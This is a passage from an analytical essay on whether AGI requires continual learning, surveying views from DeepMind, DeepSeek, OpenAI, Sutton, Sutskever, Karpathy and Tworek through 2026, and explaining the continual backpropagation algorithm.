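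Vinyals also thought memory might be the next big development after reasoning. He preferred to give each user something like a personal set of files rather than a separate set of weights, because he thought this more practical at Google's scale. A data centre's chips load one set of weights and run many users' requests through it together. If every user had different weights, the chips would have to fetch and apply a different set for each request. LoRA layers reduce this extra work but don't remove it. Files also avoid the repeated retraining that Mowshowitz objected to, because the next model can read them too.

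Hassabis and Vinyals, two leading figures at the same lab, favoured different places for storing what a model learns. They did not quite contradict each other, since Hassabis was describing an ideal in January and Vinyals a practical choice. Files, which Vinyals chose, are a good place for facts about a user or a project, but he wanted training to produce something broader, a model that can learn new rules, adapt to new surroundings and get stronger through experience. Such a model might make very good use of its files, but files alone would not give it that ability.

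### New leadership in August 2026

Within three months of the podcast, neither man was in charge of Gemini. Google announced a reorganisation on 5 August 2026 in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

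Nolan (2026) explains in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the change came at a bad time for the company. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target. Noam Shazeer, another co-leader of Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Vinyals also left to found Discovery Loop with Jeff Dean and two other Google researchers. Their company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering.

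Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and praised the progress of new models, including Gemini 4, which Google had not yet released. Their progress may explain his shorter forecast better than Isomorphic's results do, although he did not say so.

Kavukcuoglu does not appear to have said anything directly about continual learning since he took over. The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* is about Google's strategy and when autonomous systems will arrive. In a later interview, covered by 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) on 30 November, he called AGI the lab's "north star" but said that nobody had clearly defined what it is or what form it should take. He attributed the recent jump in Gemini's abilities to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve AI systems, and said Google would not give up human oversight of the process.

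Kavukcuoglu's remark about definitions departs from Hassabis, who said at Davos that AGI had always had a scientific definition. If there is no agreed definition, nobody can use one to show that AGI needs continual learning. Kavukcuoglu may still think it does. Before his promotion, he saw AGI as a research problem without a known solution. Buteau's *Lessons from Koray Kavukcuoglu* quotes him as saying in an earlier interview, "We do not have the recipe of how to build AGI."

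Recursive self-improvement also differs from continual learning because it makes the next model better, while each released model can remain as fixed as before. A lab that can produce better models quickly may feel less need for one that learns in use, at least for general skills. But its models would still have no way to learn one firm's habits from working there. Kavukcuoglu said that Google's strategy had not changed and that he still worked closely with Hassabis, but he acknowledged that Hassabis's attention had moved away from frontier language models. Hassabis's statements from January are therefore not a reliable guide to what the Gemini team is now trying to build.

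### Liang Wenfeng's staircase

DeepSeek is known for releasing strong models openly. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, keeps a low profile, and the evidence for his views on continual learning comes from accounts of a private meeting with investors on 20 May 2026. Remarks from the meeting circulated in China for weeks. On 22 July, elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) published 52 of them, with a warning that some of the wording might differ from the original. A long transcript, 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), appeared the next day on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The editors cautioned that they had not heard the recording, that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript, and that it had been produced with speech recognition and AI editing.

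*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), published in the newspaper *National Business Daily*, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the record's authenticity. English-language coverage began that month with *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) and continued into October, when EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) repeated that there was no official confirmation. The main ideas are probably Liang's, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact wording.

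According to this record, Liang thinks AI no longer lacks taste or intuition but still lacks continual learning. A person keeps learning at work, whereas a user has to give an AI all the context for a task, which Liang considers almost impossible. He concludes that AI cannot replace employees yet. In his opinion, models that can't learn continually won't deserve to be called a new generation. He also told investors that nobody in the world had found a good method, because learning consists of many different things.

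Liang describes the route to AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. The step for 2026 was agents, and continual learning comes next. He expects robots to come last, after a "gradual singularity" in which models can do everything people can, including developing better AI.

This order is the reverse of Kokotajlo's, in which automated AI research comes first and leads to human-like learning. Kavukcuoglu's account of Gemini suggests that AI can at least contribute a good deal to AI research before anyone has solved continual learning. Liang also wanted DeepSeek's next model to help with the company's own development, and called that the fastest way to AGI, so his staircase may only mean that full automation has to wait for continual learning.

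A shortage of computing power makes it harder for DeepSeek to solve the problem itself. 虎嗅网 reports that the company has roughly 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips or their equivalent, about a tenth of what the leading American labs have. Liang thought the shortage also limited how many experiments Chinese researchers could run.

Liang and Hassabis agree on continual learning but on little else. At Davos, Hassabis called world models, which simulate how the physical world behaves, essential for AGI because they would let a system plan far ahead. Liang thinks they have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence, and he leaves physical skill until after models can do everything people can. Their agreement despite such different plans is modest evidence that continual learning is a real gap, though by May 2026 the idea was so common in the field that neither is likely to have reached it independently.

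### Is the requirement true by definition?

An obvious objection to Hassabis's argument is that it only reflects how he defines "AGI" and doesn't show what AI systems need. By his definition, AGI must have every human cognitive ability. People can learn continually, so AGI must too, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The objection is correct about the requirement itself, since someone who uses a weaker definition can say that AGI has arrived without contradicting Hassabis. But it is not enough to complain that he sets the bar too high. His definition would still include continual learning without Einstein, Picasso and the athletes, because it is about the most ordinary ability on the list, one that every new clerk has.

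Continual learning can stop being a requirement for AGI only if AGI is defined by most human abilities, or success at most tasks, rather than all human abilities. 财联社 defines AGI roughly this way, as AI that equals or beats people at the great majority of tasks. Even then, it depends on what counts as a task. Sorting one batch of payments does not require continual learning, but looking after a firm's accounts for a year might. The argument then shifts from definitions to whether notes and a long context window can get an AI through the year, which is what Patel and his critics were arguing about.

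Liang's argument largely avoids the objection because it is about whether companies can replace their employees. If firms hand over whole jobs to models that don't learn, he will have been wrong, however AGI is defined. He may well underestimate how much context a company can supply by connecting a model to its documents and messages, though knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to supply.

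Hassabis also makes factual claims that could turn out to be false. One is that a good personal assistant has to learn from its user. Another is about whether bigger models will acquire the missing abilities without a new idea, and his answer to that changed between January and May. The definition also doesn't specify how a system should learn. It requires a system that can "exhibit" human abilities, so an AI that learned a job thoroughly by keeping files, as Vinyals would prefer, ought to qualify even if its weights never changed.

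Suppose a model with fixed weights passed Hassabis's 1911 test by producing general relativity. It would have shown the kind of creativity he values most, yet he would have to deny that it was AGI if it could not learn an office job over six months. Many people would find that an odd use of the term. But Einstein needed years and several failed attempts to get to his theory, and each attempt built on what he had learned from the previous ones. If discoveries of this kind depend on such learning, then scientific creativity requires continual learning, however AGI is defined. Nobody has run the test on a model that could settle this.

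In October 2026, Hassabis kept the word "all" in the definition while cutting his estimate to two or three years. Taken literally, this means he was predicting that AI would have continual learning, and everything else on his list, by about 2029.

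## A different kind of learner: Sutton, Sutskever, Karpathy and Tworek

Hassabis thought scaling existing methods might still be enough for AGI. Richard Sutton, Ilya Sutskever and Jerry Tworek doubt it, because they think a system that learns as it goes needs a different kind of training. Andrej Karpathy is less radical, but in 2025 he expected the work to take about a decade. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, and Tworek led the development of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

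### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton dislikes the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. "It's just learning," he says in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab.

Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Sutton finds this obvious, since the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that the two largest AI systems could not fully model each other, because each would be as complex as the other. An agent can therefore only approximate the world roughly. The most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep adjusting it. For example, a model of limited size cannot hold the habits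 of every firm, but it could learn those of the firm that uses it.

According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton expect their hypothesis to hold even as computing power grows exponentially, partly because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. The same work contrasts their view with the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that different neural networks converge on one shared picture of reality as they grow. If the platonic hypothesis is right, an agent with rich enough training could work in the real world without learning anything more.

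The big world argument makes a good case that no fixed model can be the best possible one everywhere. But it doesn't rule out a fixed model that is good enough for office work, or one that adapts to a new place without new weights. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, suggested that the weights could hold skills common to everyone while the context holds personal details. Javed agreed that context can handle some of this, but insisted that the weights must also be able to change. His example was people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet.

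No set of notes could replace that kind of relearning, but an accountant's assistant rarely has to relearn anything so basic. Shibhansh Dohare, who has worked with Sutton on continual learning, told Transformer that many academics are thinking about all AI systems, including robots, while much of the online debate is only about language models. A robot can run into far more kinds of surprise than a text-only model, so the argument is probably strongest for robots.

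### Why Sutton calls synthetic data a mistake

Labs increasingly train models on synthetic data generated by programs or other models. Sutton thinks this is "a big mistake". He argues that the program generating the data is small, so it can only depict a small world, and it will get that world wrong. It can't represent what an investor is thinking, or how the motors of one particular robot will wear.

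Javed objects that people still have to decide which synthetic data is worth having, and he asks who would generate it if all the engineers at the big labs went on holiday. He imagines a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To train it on synthetic data, a company would first need experts who knew what the right data looked like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them.

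Huang replied that the newest self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, and that this works well. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulations and fix them whenever they failed to match real roads. He doesn't object to simulation, but wants the agent to build its own from experience so that it can correct the simulation when it is wrong.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, similarly complained to Transformer that every current approach still depends on people giving the model neatly packaged data. A human-level learner would have to gather its own data and work out for itself what problem it was facing.

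Javed's holiday question may soon have an answer, because models can increasingly do the engineers' work, including building the environments in which other models train. The programmer George Hotz had also expected the data to hold models back. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, he recalled thinking a few model generations earlier that mediocre data was bound to produce mediocre models. By 30 November 2026 he considered this "dumb", since the labs would eventually fix their RL environments.

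Sutton's 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that methods which make good use of more computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. People who believe in scaling often cite it, which puts Sutton in an awkward position. Nathan Lambert takes a similar view in his reply to calls for new algorithms. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people, when scaling alone would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Sutton answers that language models both support his lesson and illustrate the mistake it warns against. They can use enormous amounts of computing power, but they learn from what people have written, which will run out. This is a fair reading of his essay, though it applies better to pretraining than to RL on mathematics or programming, where a model can find solutions that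 nobody has written down.

### Continual backpropagation

Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would start with the step size, which sets how far a weight moves in response to each new example. He wants the network to learn a separate step size for each weight. Most would end up tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to move and leave the rest of the network's knowledge intact.

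He would combine this with continual backpropagation, an algorithm that he and his colleagues at the University of Alberta published in *Nature*. Ordinary backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, so that training can adjust the weight to reduce it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network trained this way for long enough gradually becomes worse at learning new tasks. This loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, which makes a network worse at old tasks. A network's units (its simple neuron-like parts) start out varied because their initial weights are random, but with long training many units go dormant or become too similar to one another.

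Continual backpropagation keeps adding a little of that variety back. For each new example or batch, it goes through these steps:

1. The network makes a prediction, and ordinary backpropagation adjusts the weights.
2. The algorithm updates a usefulness score, u, for each unit: u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output, and Σ|w| adds up the sizes of the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit scores low if it is nearly always silent or if the next layer largely ignores it.
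3. It exempts units that are too new, because a fresh unit has a score of zero and the algorithm would otherwise remove it at once. The exemption lasted 100 updates in one experiment and 1,000 in another.
4. Every so often, it picks the lowest-scoring of the remaining units in a layer for replacement. In a layer of 512 units, with a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per update, this happens about once every 200 updates.
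5. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's output at first. Backpropagation then either finds a use for it or leaves it with a low score.

The main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The researchers paired up its 1,000 categories to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. A single network learned the tasks one after another, with 1,200 training pictures and 200 test pictures for each. With ordinary backpropagation, it got up to 88% right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as badly as a linear network, which cannot learn complex patterns. With continual backpropagation, it showed no such decline over 5,000 tasks. A much simpler method, penalizing large weights, also kept the network learning, though not quite as well.

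In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation removed this gap. The team also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. A standard RL algorithm did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the robot's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, the robot kept improving throughout the 50-million-step experiment.

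These results are strong evidence that plasticity loss is real and that a small change can prevent it, but they don't support Sutton's claim about forgetting. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the researchers kept training on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the result. Sutton's proposed cure for forgetting depends mainly on the learned step sizes, and he said he hoped to combine these with continual backpropagation "in the next couple years".

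Dohare and colleagues did not test a language model, because a systematic study would have needed many training runs that cost millions of dollars each. In a cheaper experiment with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, although even the largest lost some. The researchers also note that the problem may not appear when a network learns only a few tasks. It might therefore affect a model that learned every day for years, even if labs that train models in a handful of stages never encounter it.

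Javed does not think anyone can add these methods to an existing model. A lab would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn while it gained its knowledge. He expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks the big labs can't accept because they have products to sell. He may be right, but until someone trains such a model, there is no evidence that these methods work at a commercial scale, whereas replay has at least worked on a small language model.

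### Sutskever's superintelligent teenager

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that two terms, "AGI" and "pre-training", had misled the field. People adopted "AGI" in reaction to narrow programs that could only play chess. Then pre-training made models better at more or less everything at once, which encouraged people to imagine a finished mind that could already do every job. By that standard, Sutskever said, "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead.

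Sutskever pictures superintelligence as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager and brilliant student who doesn't know very much yet. Its developer would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn on the job. Hassabis defines AGI by the abilities it can exhibit, whereas Sutskever cares about whether a system can acquire them.

Sutskever doesn't think existing methods will produce such a learner, because models generalise so much worse than people do. Evolution may have given people a head start. He accepts this explanation for seeing and walking, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years, but not for mathematics or programming, which are far too recent. He concludes that people probably "just have better machine learning, period". The argument is good but not conclusive, since mathematics may draw on much older abilities such as spatial reasoning.

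Sutskever also gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. The teenager has what RL researchers call a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. Sutskever believes there is a principle behind this that machines could use. He said he had opinions about what it was but could not discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can assess the most important part of his case. He also said that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could be an obstacle.

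Sutskever said that deploying such a system would itself involve a period of learning by trial and error. His company planned to work towards superintelligence without selling weaker models along the way, but he said it would still release the result gradually. Over the previous year he had come to consider gradual release more important, because most people, including those who work on AI, can't imagine very powerful AI until they see it.

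Tests before release would therefore cover only the beginner. They might show how quickly it learns and how it behaves at the start, but not what knowledge or goals its copies will have after a year in hospitals and law firms. Yejin Choi's worry about outdated safety tests applies most strongly here, since the system would gain nearly all of its skills after the tests. A cautious company would have to limit who can use the system at first, control how fast it learns and in which jobs, and test it again as it learns.

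When Patel argued that copies of a model could pool what they learn in different jobs, Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely in that case. He said capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but he wasn't sure how to do it. He also expected different companies to dominate different fields, since a firm that had spent heavily on teaching its AI litigation would be hard to catch. Patel objected that one company could put a copy of its model into every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that this wouldn't happen. Patel seems to have the better argument if copying a trained model stays as cheap as it is now.

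Sutskever predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records his view that an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research would follow. A year later, there was no sign of current methods petering out. In late November 2026, geohot wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to beat him at writing small blocks of code, and that Google's Gemini Neon was the first to beat him at GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run fast. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had also directed a group of other models in building a server that performed better than any he could have written in the same time.

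This counts against the expectation that progress would level off in 2026, but it doesn't refute Sutskever's central claim. He said that models would continue to improve without becoming "it", a system that learns as well as a person, and that such a system was 5 to 20 years away, which means 2030 to 2045. His prediction is hard to refute because it is compatible with almost any progress short of a human-like learner built with existing methods. Like Sutskever, Hotz thinks models could become much more efficient with data, given how little the brain needs.

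### Karpathy's decade and his "three or four or five"

In *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel asked Karpathy why he spoke of the "decade of agents". Karpathy said he was reacting to people who had called 2025 the year of agents. Zvi names OpenAI's Greg Brockman as one of them. By an agent, Karpathy meant something a company could hire as an employee or intern. Willison (2025), who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before, noticed that he and Karpathy were using different definitions.

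Karpathy thought that agents lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input or operate a computer properly, and had no continual learning. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said. His estimate of a decade was for solving all of these problems, not just continual learning. He based it on about 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out, and said that when he averaged it out, it just felt like a decade.

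Karpathy said language models lack an equivalent of sleep. In his account, a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and during sleep the brain distils some of it into its own weights. To do the same, a model would need to go over what happened, generate practice material from it and train on that, perhaps changing only a small LoRA layer for each user.

A model's own output has too little variety to make good training data. Karpathy said that if you ask a model to reflect on a chapter of a book ten times, all ten answers will be much the same, just as ChatGPT seemed to know only about three jokes. Any one answer looks fine, but a model that trains on too many of them gets worse. This may be the most useful objection any of the four makes, because it identifies a specific fault in a method that people want to use. Marek and colleagues successfully trained models on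 text the models had generated, but that text only had to preserve what the models already knew, whereas Karpathy is talking about text that teaches something new.

In the interview, Karpathy criticized how RL learns from success. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a problem and three succeed, RL reinforces every step of those three, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would instead review which parts had gone well. Karpathy expected a major update to training algorithms along those lines, and then added that "we need three or four or five more". He was counting major changes in how language models learn. Transformer reports him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, which sounds much more optimistic than a decade, but he didn't say that these changes would solve it.

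Read this way, the two remarks are fairly consistent. Karpathy said that an earlier change of this size, turning pretrained models into assistants by training them on example conversations, had taken two to three years. Three to five changes in sequence at that pace would take 6 to 15 years. He also stressed that publishing an idea is easier than making it work in full generality at a frontier lab.

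Karpathy is much closer to the labs than Sutton is. Sutton admires how squirrels learn, but Karpathy is wary of comparisons with animals because evolution builds so much into them. A zebra, for example, can run within minutes of being born. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model a similar head start. He expects that in ten years AI will still be giant neural networks trained by much the same basic method.

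One of Karpathy's reasons for expecting slow progress now looks weaker. He had just written nanochat, a small but complete system for building a chatbot, and had found coding agents of little use because the code was unusual. They kept trying to put back a standard component that he had left out on purpose. He told Patel that models were not very good at writing code nobody had written before, and agreed that this was why his timelines were longer than those of people who expect AI to automate AI research. Thirteen months later, Hotz was losing to models at writing GPU kernels, another specialised task where standard solutions are often not good enough.

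Karpathy may have changed his mind about this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026) reported on 19 May that he had joined Anthropic to help train new models. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (2026), which cites TechCrunch and Axios, his job is to use Claude to speed up research on pretraining. He probably would not have accepted the job if he still thought models were no help with new code. He does not appear to have said publicly since then how long he expects continual learning to take.

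### Tworek and the model that gets stuck

Tworek left OpenAI after seven years and gave a podcast interview soon afterwards. According to Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary dated 29 January, his biggest change of mind was concluding that AGI requires continual learning. He said that "intelligence always finds a way", but that current models become "hopeless pretty quickly" once they fail at something. The user can paste in error messages, try other prompts or offer encouragement, but the model has no way to update what it knows.

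He traces this to the fragility of training. Developers have to work hard to keep a training run stable, or it "explodes" and produces a bad model. People absorb new information all day, and it very rarely makes them incoherent. Tworek calls human learning "anti-fragile", meaning that it gets stronger under stress.

Fragile training would explain why a stuck model stays stuck. To get past the obstacle, the model would have to learn from its own failures, which are few and specific to the situation. Training on them with no engineers watching could damage the model, so the company leaves the weights unchanged and the user has to wait for the next release.

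By Tworek's account, the next release often does help. Every quarter the labs bring out a better model, largely by adding data on whatever the previous one was bad at. He called this cycle "really powerful" but slow, and saw "basically no limits" to how good a model can become at what it is trained for. But he doubted that models do well outside their training. He said more RL might improve this, or it might take something fundamentally new, and he leaned towards the latter. His position is more cautious than the "never" in the summary's title.

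Another claim in the summary is that a model either solves a problem on its first approach or doesn't solve it at all. That can't be literally true, because reasoning models like the ones Tworek helped create often notice a mistake, back up and try something else. A model gets stuck when it runs out of things to try, and better training keeps delaying that point. In early 2025 Claude was struggling through a Pokémon game. By November 2026, geohot was reporting that models had beaten *Pokémon Red*, a long game with plenty of places to get stuck. But the game is old and people have written many guides to it, so it is a poor substitute for Tworek's example of a surgeon who draws on long experience to go against established practice successfully.

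Scaling up has weakened Tworek's complaint that models give up too soon, but not his complaint that they learn nothing lasting from failure.

Tworek suspects that nobody has solved continual learning because the research has to happen at a large scale. Only a few labs can afford that, and they have been busy with RL, which they already know works. A lab that tries something different risks losing customers to rivals that don't. If he is right, the problem may be easier than its long history suggests, because few people with enough computing power have seriously tried to solve it.

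## OpenAI: from Altman's missing piece to Brockman's claim of AGI

In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5 was not AGI, partly because it did not keep learning after its release. Thirteen months later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told reporters that he personally thought the company had reached AGI. In an interview published the next day, he said it was a detail whether a model's memories have to go into its weights.

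### "Still missing something"

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense of the term, which suggested he thought nothing essential was missing. At a Sequoia Capital event in May, he described his ideal as a small reasoning model whose weights never changed to suit the user, with a trillion tokens of context, enough to hold a person's whole life.

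He was more cautious at a press briefing before GPT-5's release that August. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* quotes his remarks from Business Insider. Altman called GPT-5 "generally intelligent" but said that, by most people's definition of AGI, it was missing "something quite important, or many things quite important". One big gap, he said, was that GPT-5 is "not a model that continuously learns as it's deployed". He said such learning "to me feels like AGI".

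The article's summary line attributes the failure to reach AGI to this gap alone, but Altman gave it as one item on a list and did not say that closing it would be enough. He also did not mention weights, although "a model that continuously learns" most naturally describes a change in the model itself. Learning from whatever it finds also involves much more than remembering a user's preferences.

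Altman had a commercial reason to be careful with the word "AGI". Windows Central mentions reports that OpenAI might declare AGI early to get out of its partnership with Microsoft, which would then lose access to OpenAI's technology. Calling GPT-5 AGI could have started a legal fight. But he could have avoided one without naming a particular technical gap, so he probably meant what he said about learning.

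Two months later he was vaguer about the goal. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence, whatever it's called these days". He expected most people to want a single AI service for their whole life that would "still know you" when you signed in to another company's app. This is personalisation, which a model can offer without getting better at its work. An assistant may remember how an accountant likes her reports and still make the same mistakes months later.

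### Brockman's 70 to 80 percent

In April 2026 Brockman gave Kantrowitz a long interview, published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on the GPT models. Brockman said the company had settled the debate about how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". His term "text models" included speech and image generation built on the same architecture.

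Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AGI had already arrived. Brockman put himself at "basically like 70-80% there" because the models' abilities were still uneven. He said they were superhuman at writing code but struggled with some very basic things that people can do. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would still be uneven but able to do "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer". He acknowledged that deciding what counts as AGI was more of a vibe than a science.

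That standard did not include learning after release. He mentioned two weaker forms of it elsewhere in the interview. He compared using ChatGPT when it had no memory to talking to a stranger, and thought it far more powerful when it remembers past conversations. He also wanted OpenAI to study how people use its models and feed that back into training, which would improve the next model but leave the current one unchanged.

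At another Sequoia event that month, Brockman said that OpenAI had a formal definition of AGI but that everyone has their own intuitions about it. In his view, the models were "about 80% of the way there". He added a condition, saying that the models are remarkably capable "if you give it all the context" (*OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, 2026). His example was an engineer who had got no value from any model between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3. One night the engineer gave a newer model his design for a complicated systems project that he expected to take his team a week. By morning the model had built it, found that it was slow, measured where the time went and improved it several times.

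This is striking progress within one task. But the engineer had written the design first, and nothing in the story suggests the model would start the next job knowing more than it did before this one.

Brockman thought people should no longer have to explain things to the AI. OpenAI had that day announced Chronicle, a tool that watches what a user does on a computer and forms memories of it. He described getting enough information to the AI as a one-time investment. But in a second interview with Kantrowitz, posted on 1 July as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), he said that a hundred new colleagues with several Nobel prizes each would not be much use to a company that never invited them to a meeting. Context had to reach the AI "not just statically but dynamically" as the business changed, he said. The two remarks are consistent if a company builds the connections once and then keeps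 sending new information through them.

Liang Wenfeng reportedly considers it almost impossible for a user to give an AI all the context for a task. Brockman is in effect betting that software can collect that context instead. Collecting context can supply missing information, but not missing experience. If the accountant's firm changes its payment codes at a meeting, an assistant with access to the minutes will use the new codes, but access to the files alone won't give it an experienced clerk's feel for the clients.

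Altman's account of the problem had moved in the same direction. In July 2026 he told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In a conversation with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, summarised in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said the technical pieces were in place and the main limit was how little useful context the AI had. He wanted future agents to take in tens of thousands of pages and help with decisions as they came up. Habit was another obstacle, and Altman admitted that he still copied and pasted from emails and kept his own to-do lists, though Codex, OpenAI's agent, could do this for him.

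Both accounts are Chinese digests of long interviews, so they may omit a remark about learning. Still, "too little context" is a much easier problem than the one he described in 2025, because a company can work on it with better products and the models it already has.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after its largest training run so far. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman told journalists he believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that users could decide for themselves about Astra. He said that if people later looked back for the moment AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him from the *Washington Post* as saying "I think we're there."

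A longer version, "For me personally, I do think we're there", also circulated. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, attributes it to Brockman's interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, but it does not appear in the published transcript. Brockman was less definite in that interview, which was recorded before the announcement. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but also that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it.

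Reporters disagreed about whether OpenAI or only its president had claimed AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, while *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI isn't officially calling it that. Horne's version fits Brockman's answer better. Asked at the briefing whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). By then, saying "AGI" had much smaller consequences for OpenAI than it would have had in August 2025.

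Brockman's April standard explains most of his move from 70 or 80 percent of the way to AGI to "there" in five months. He had said that what remained was a reliable minimum level of performance across computer tasks, and the main improvement he claimed for Astra was in using a computer. Earlier models needed a purpose-built connector for each program, whereas Astra can work with the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does. He said this had "crossed the threshold for me". By that standard, a model could reach AGI without any change in how it learns.

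### Brockman on weights and notes

Brockman's most direct statement on continual learning is in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The interviewer said he saw some connection between AGI and learning. He thought agents had become so useful because they could write things down, and asked whether this was the end state or whether AGI would be a model that learns continuously.

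Brockman answered that he cares about whether the system behaves as people would expect of "something that can learn, that can learn from you". Whether memory has to be "baked into the weights", and whether the system is a transformer at all, are "details", he said. The system might learn using a scratchpad of written notes or soft tokens, which are strings of numbers, not written by any person, that take the place of words in a model's input. He was surprised by how well the simplest method had done. Two years earlier, he said, people would have insisted on very long contexts, but a scratchpad and a shorter context go "unreasonably far".

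This position is reasonable, since an employer cares whether an assistant improves and has little reason to care where the improvement is stored. It is also close to that of Oriol Vinyals, who preferred personal files to personal weights. Brockman also takes learning seriously. In the same interview he said he was drawn to AI by Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and teach it with rewards and punishments.

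But Brockman never said that OpenAI's systems meet Patel's standard, which was a colleague who has been in the job for six months. Notes could have gone further than expected and still fall well short of that. Brockman also expected further changes in how memory works and said "we'll see what the future holds".

During 2026, OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written "skills", instructions that show its models the right way to do things at the company. Brockman also said that a number of these skills now made Astra perform worse, because it could find better methods than those people had written down. He compared them to training wheels. Mowshowitz had argued for notes over custom weights because notes survive a change of model. OpenAI's experience suggests that advice on how to do a job may not carry over well, though plain facts, such as what "NR" means at one firm, should.

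### No definition and no test

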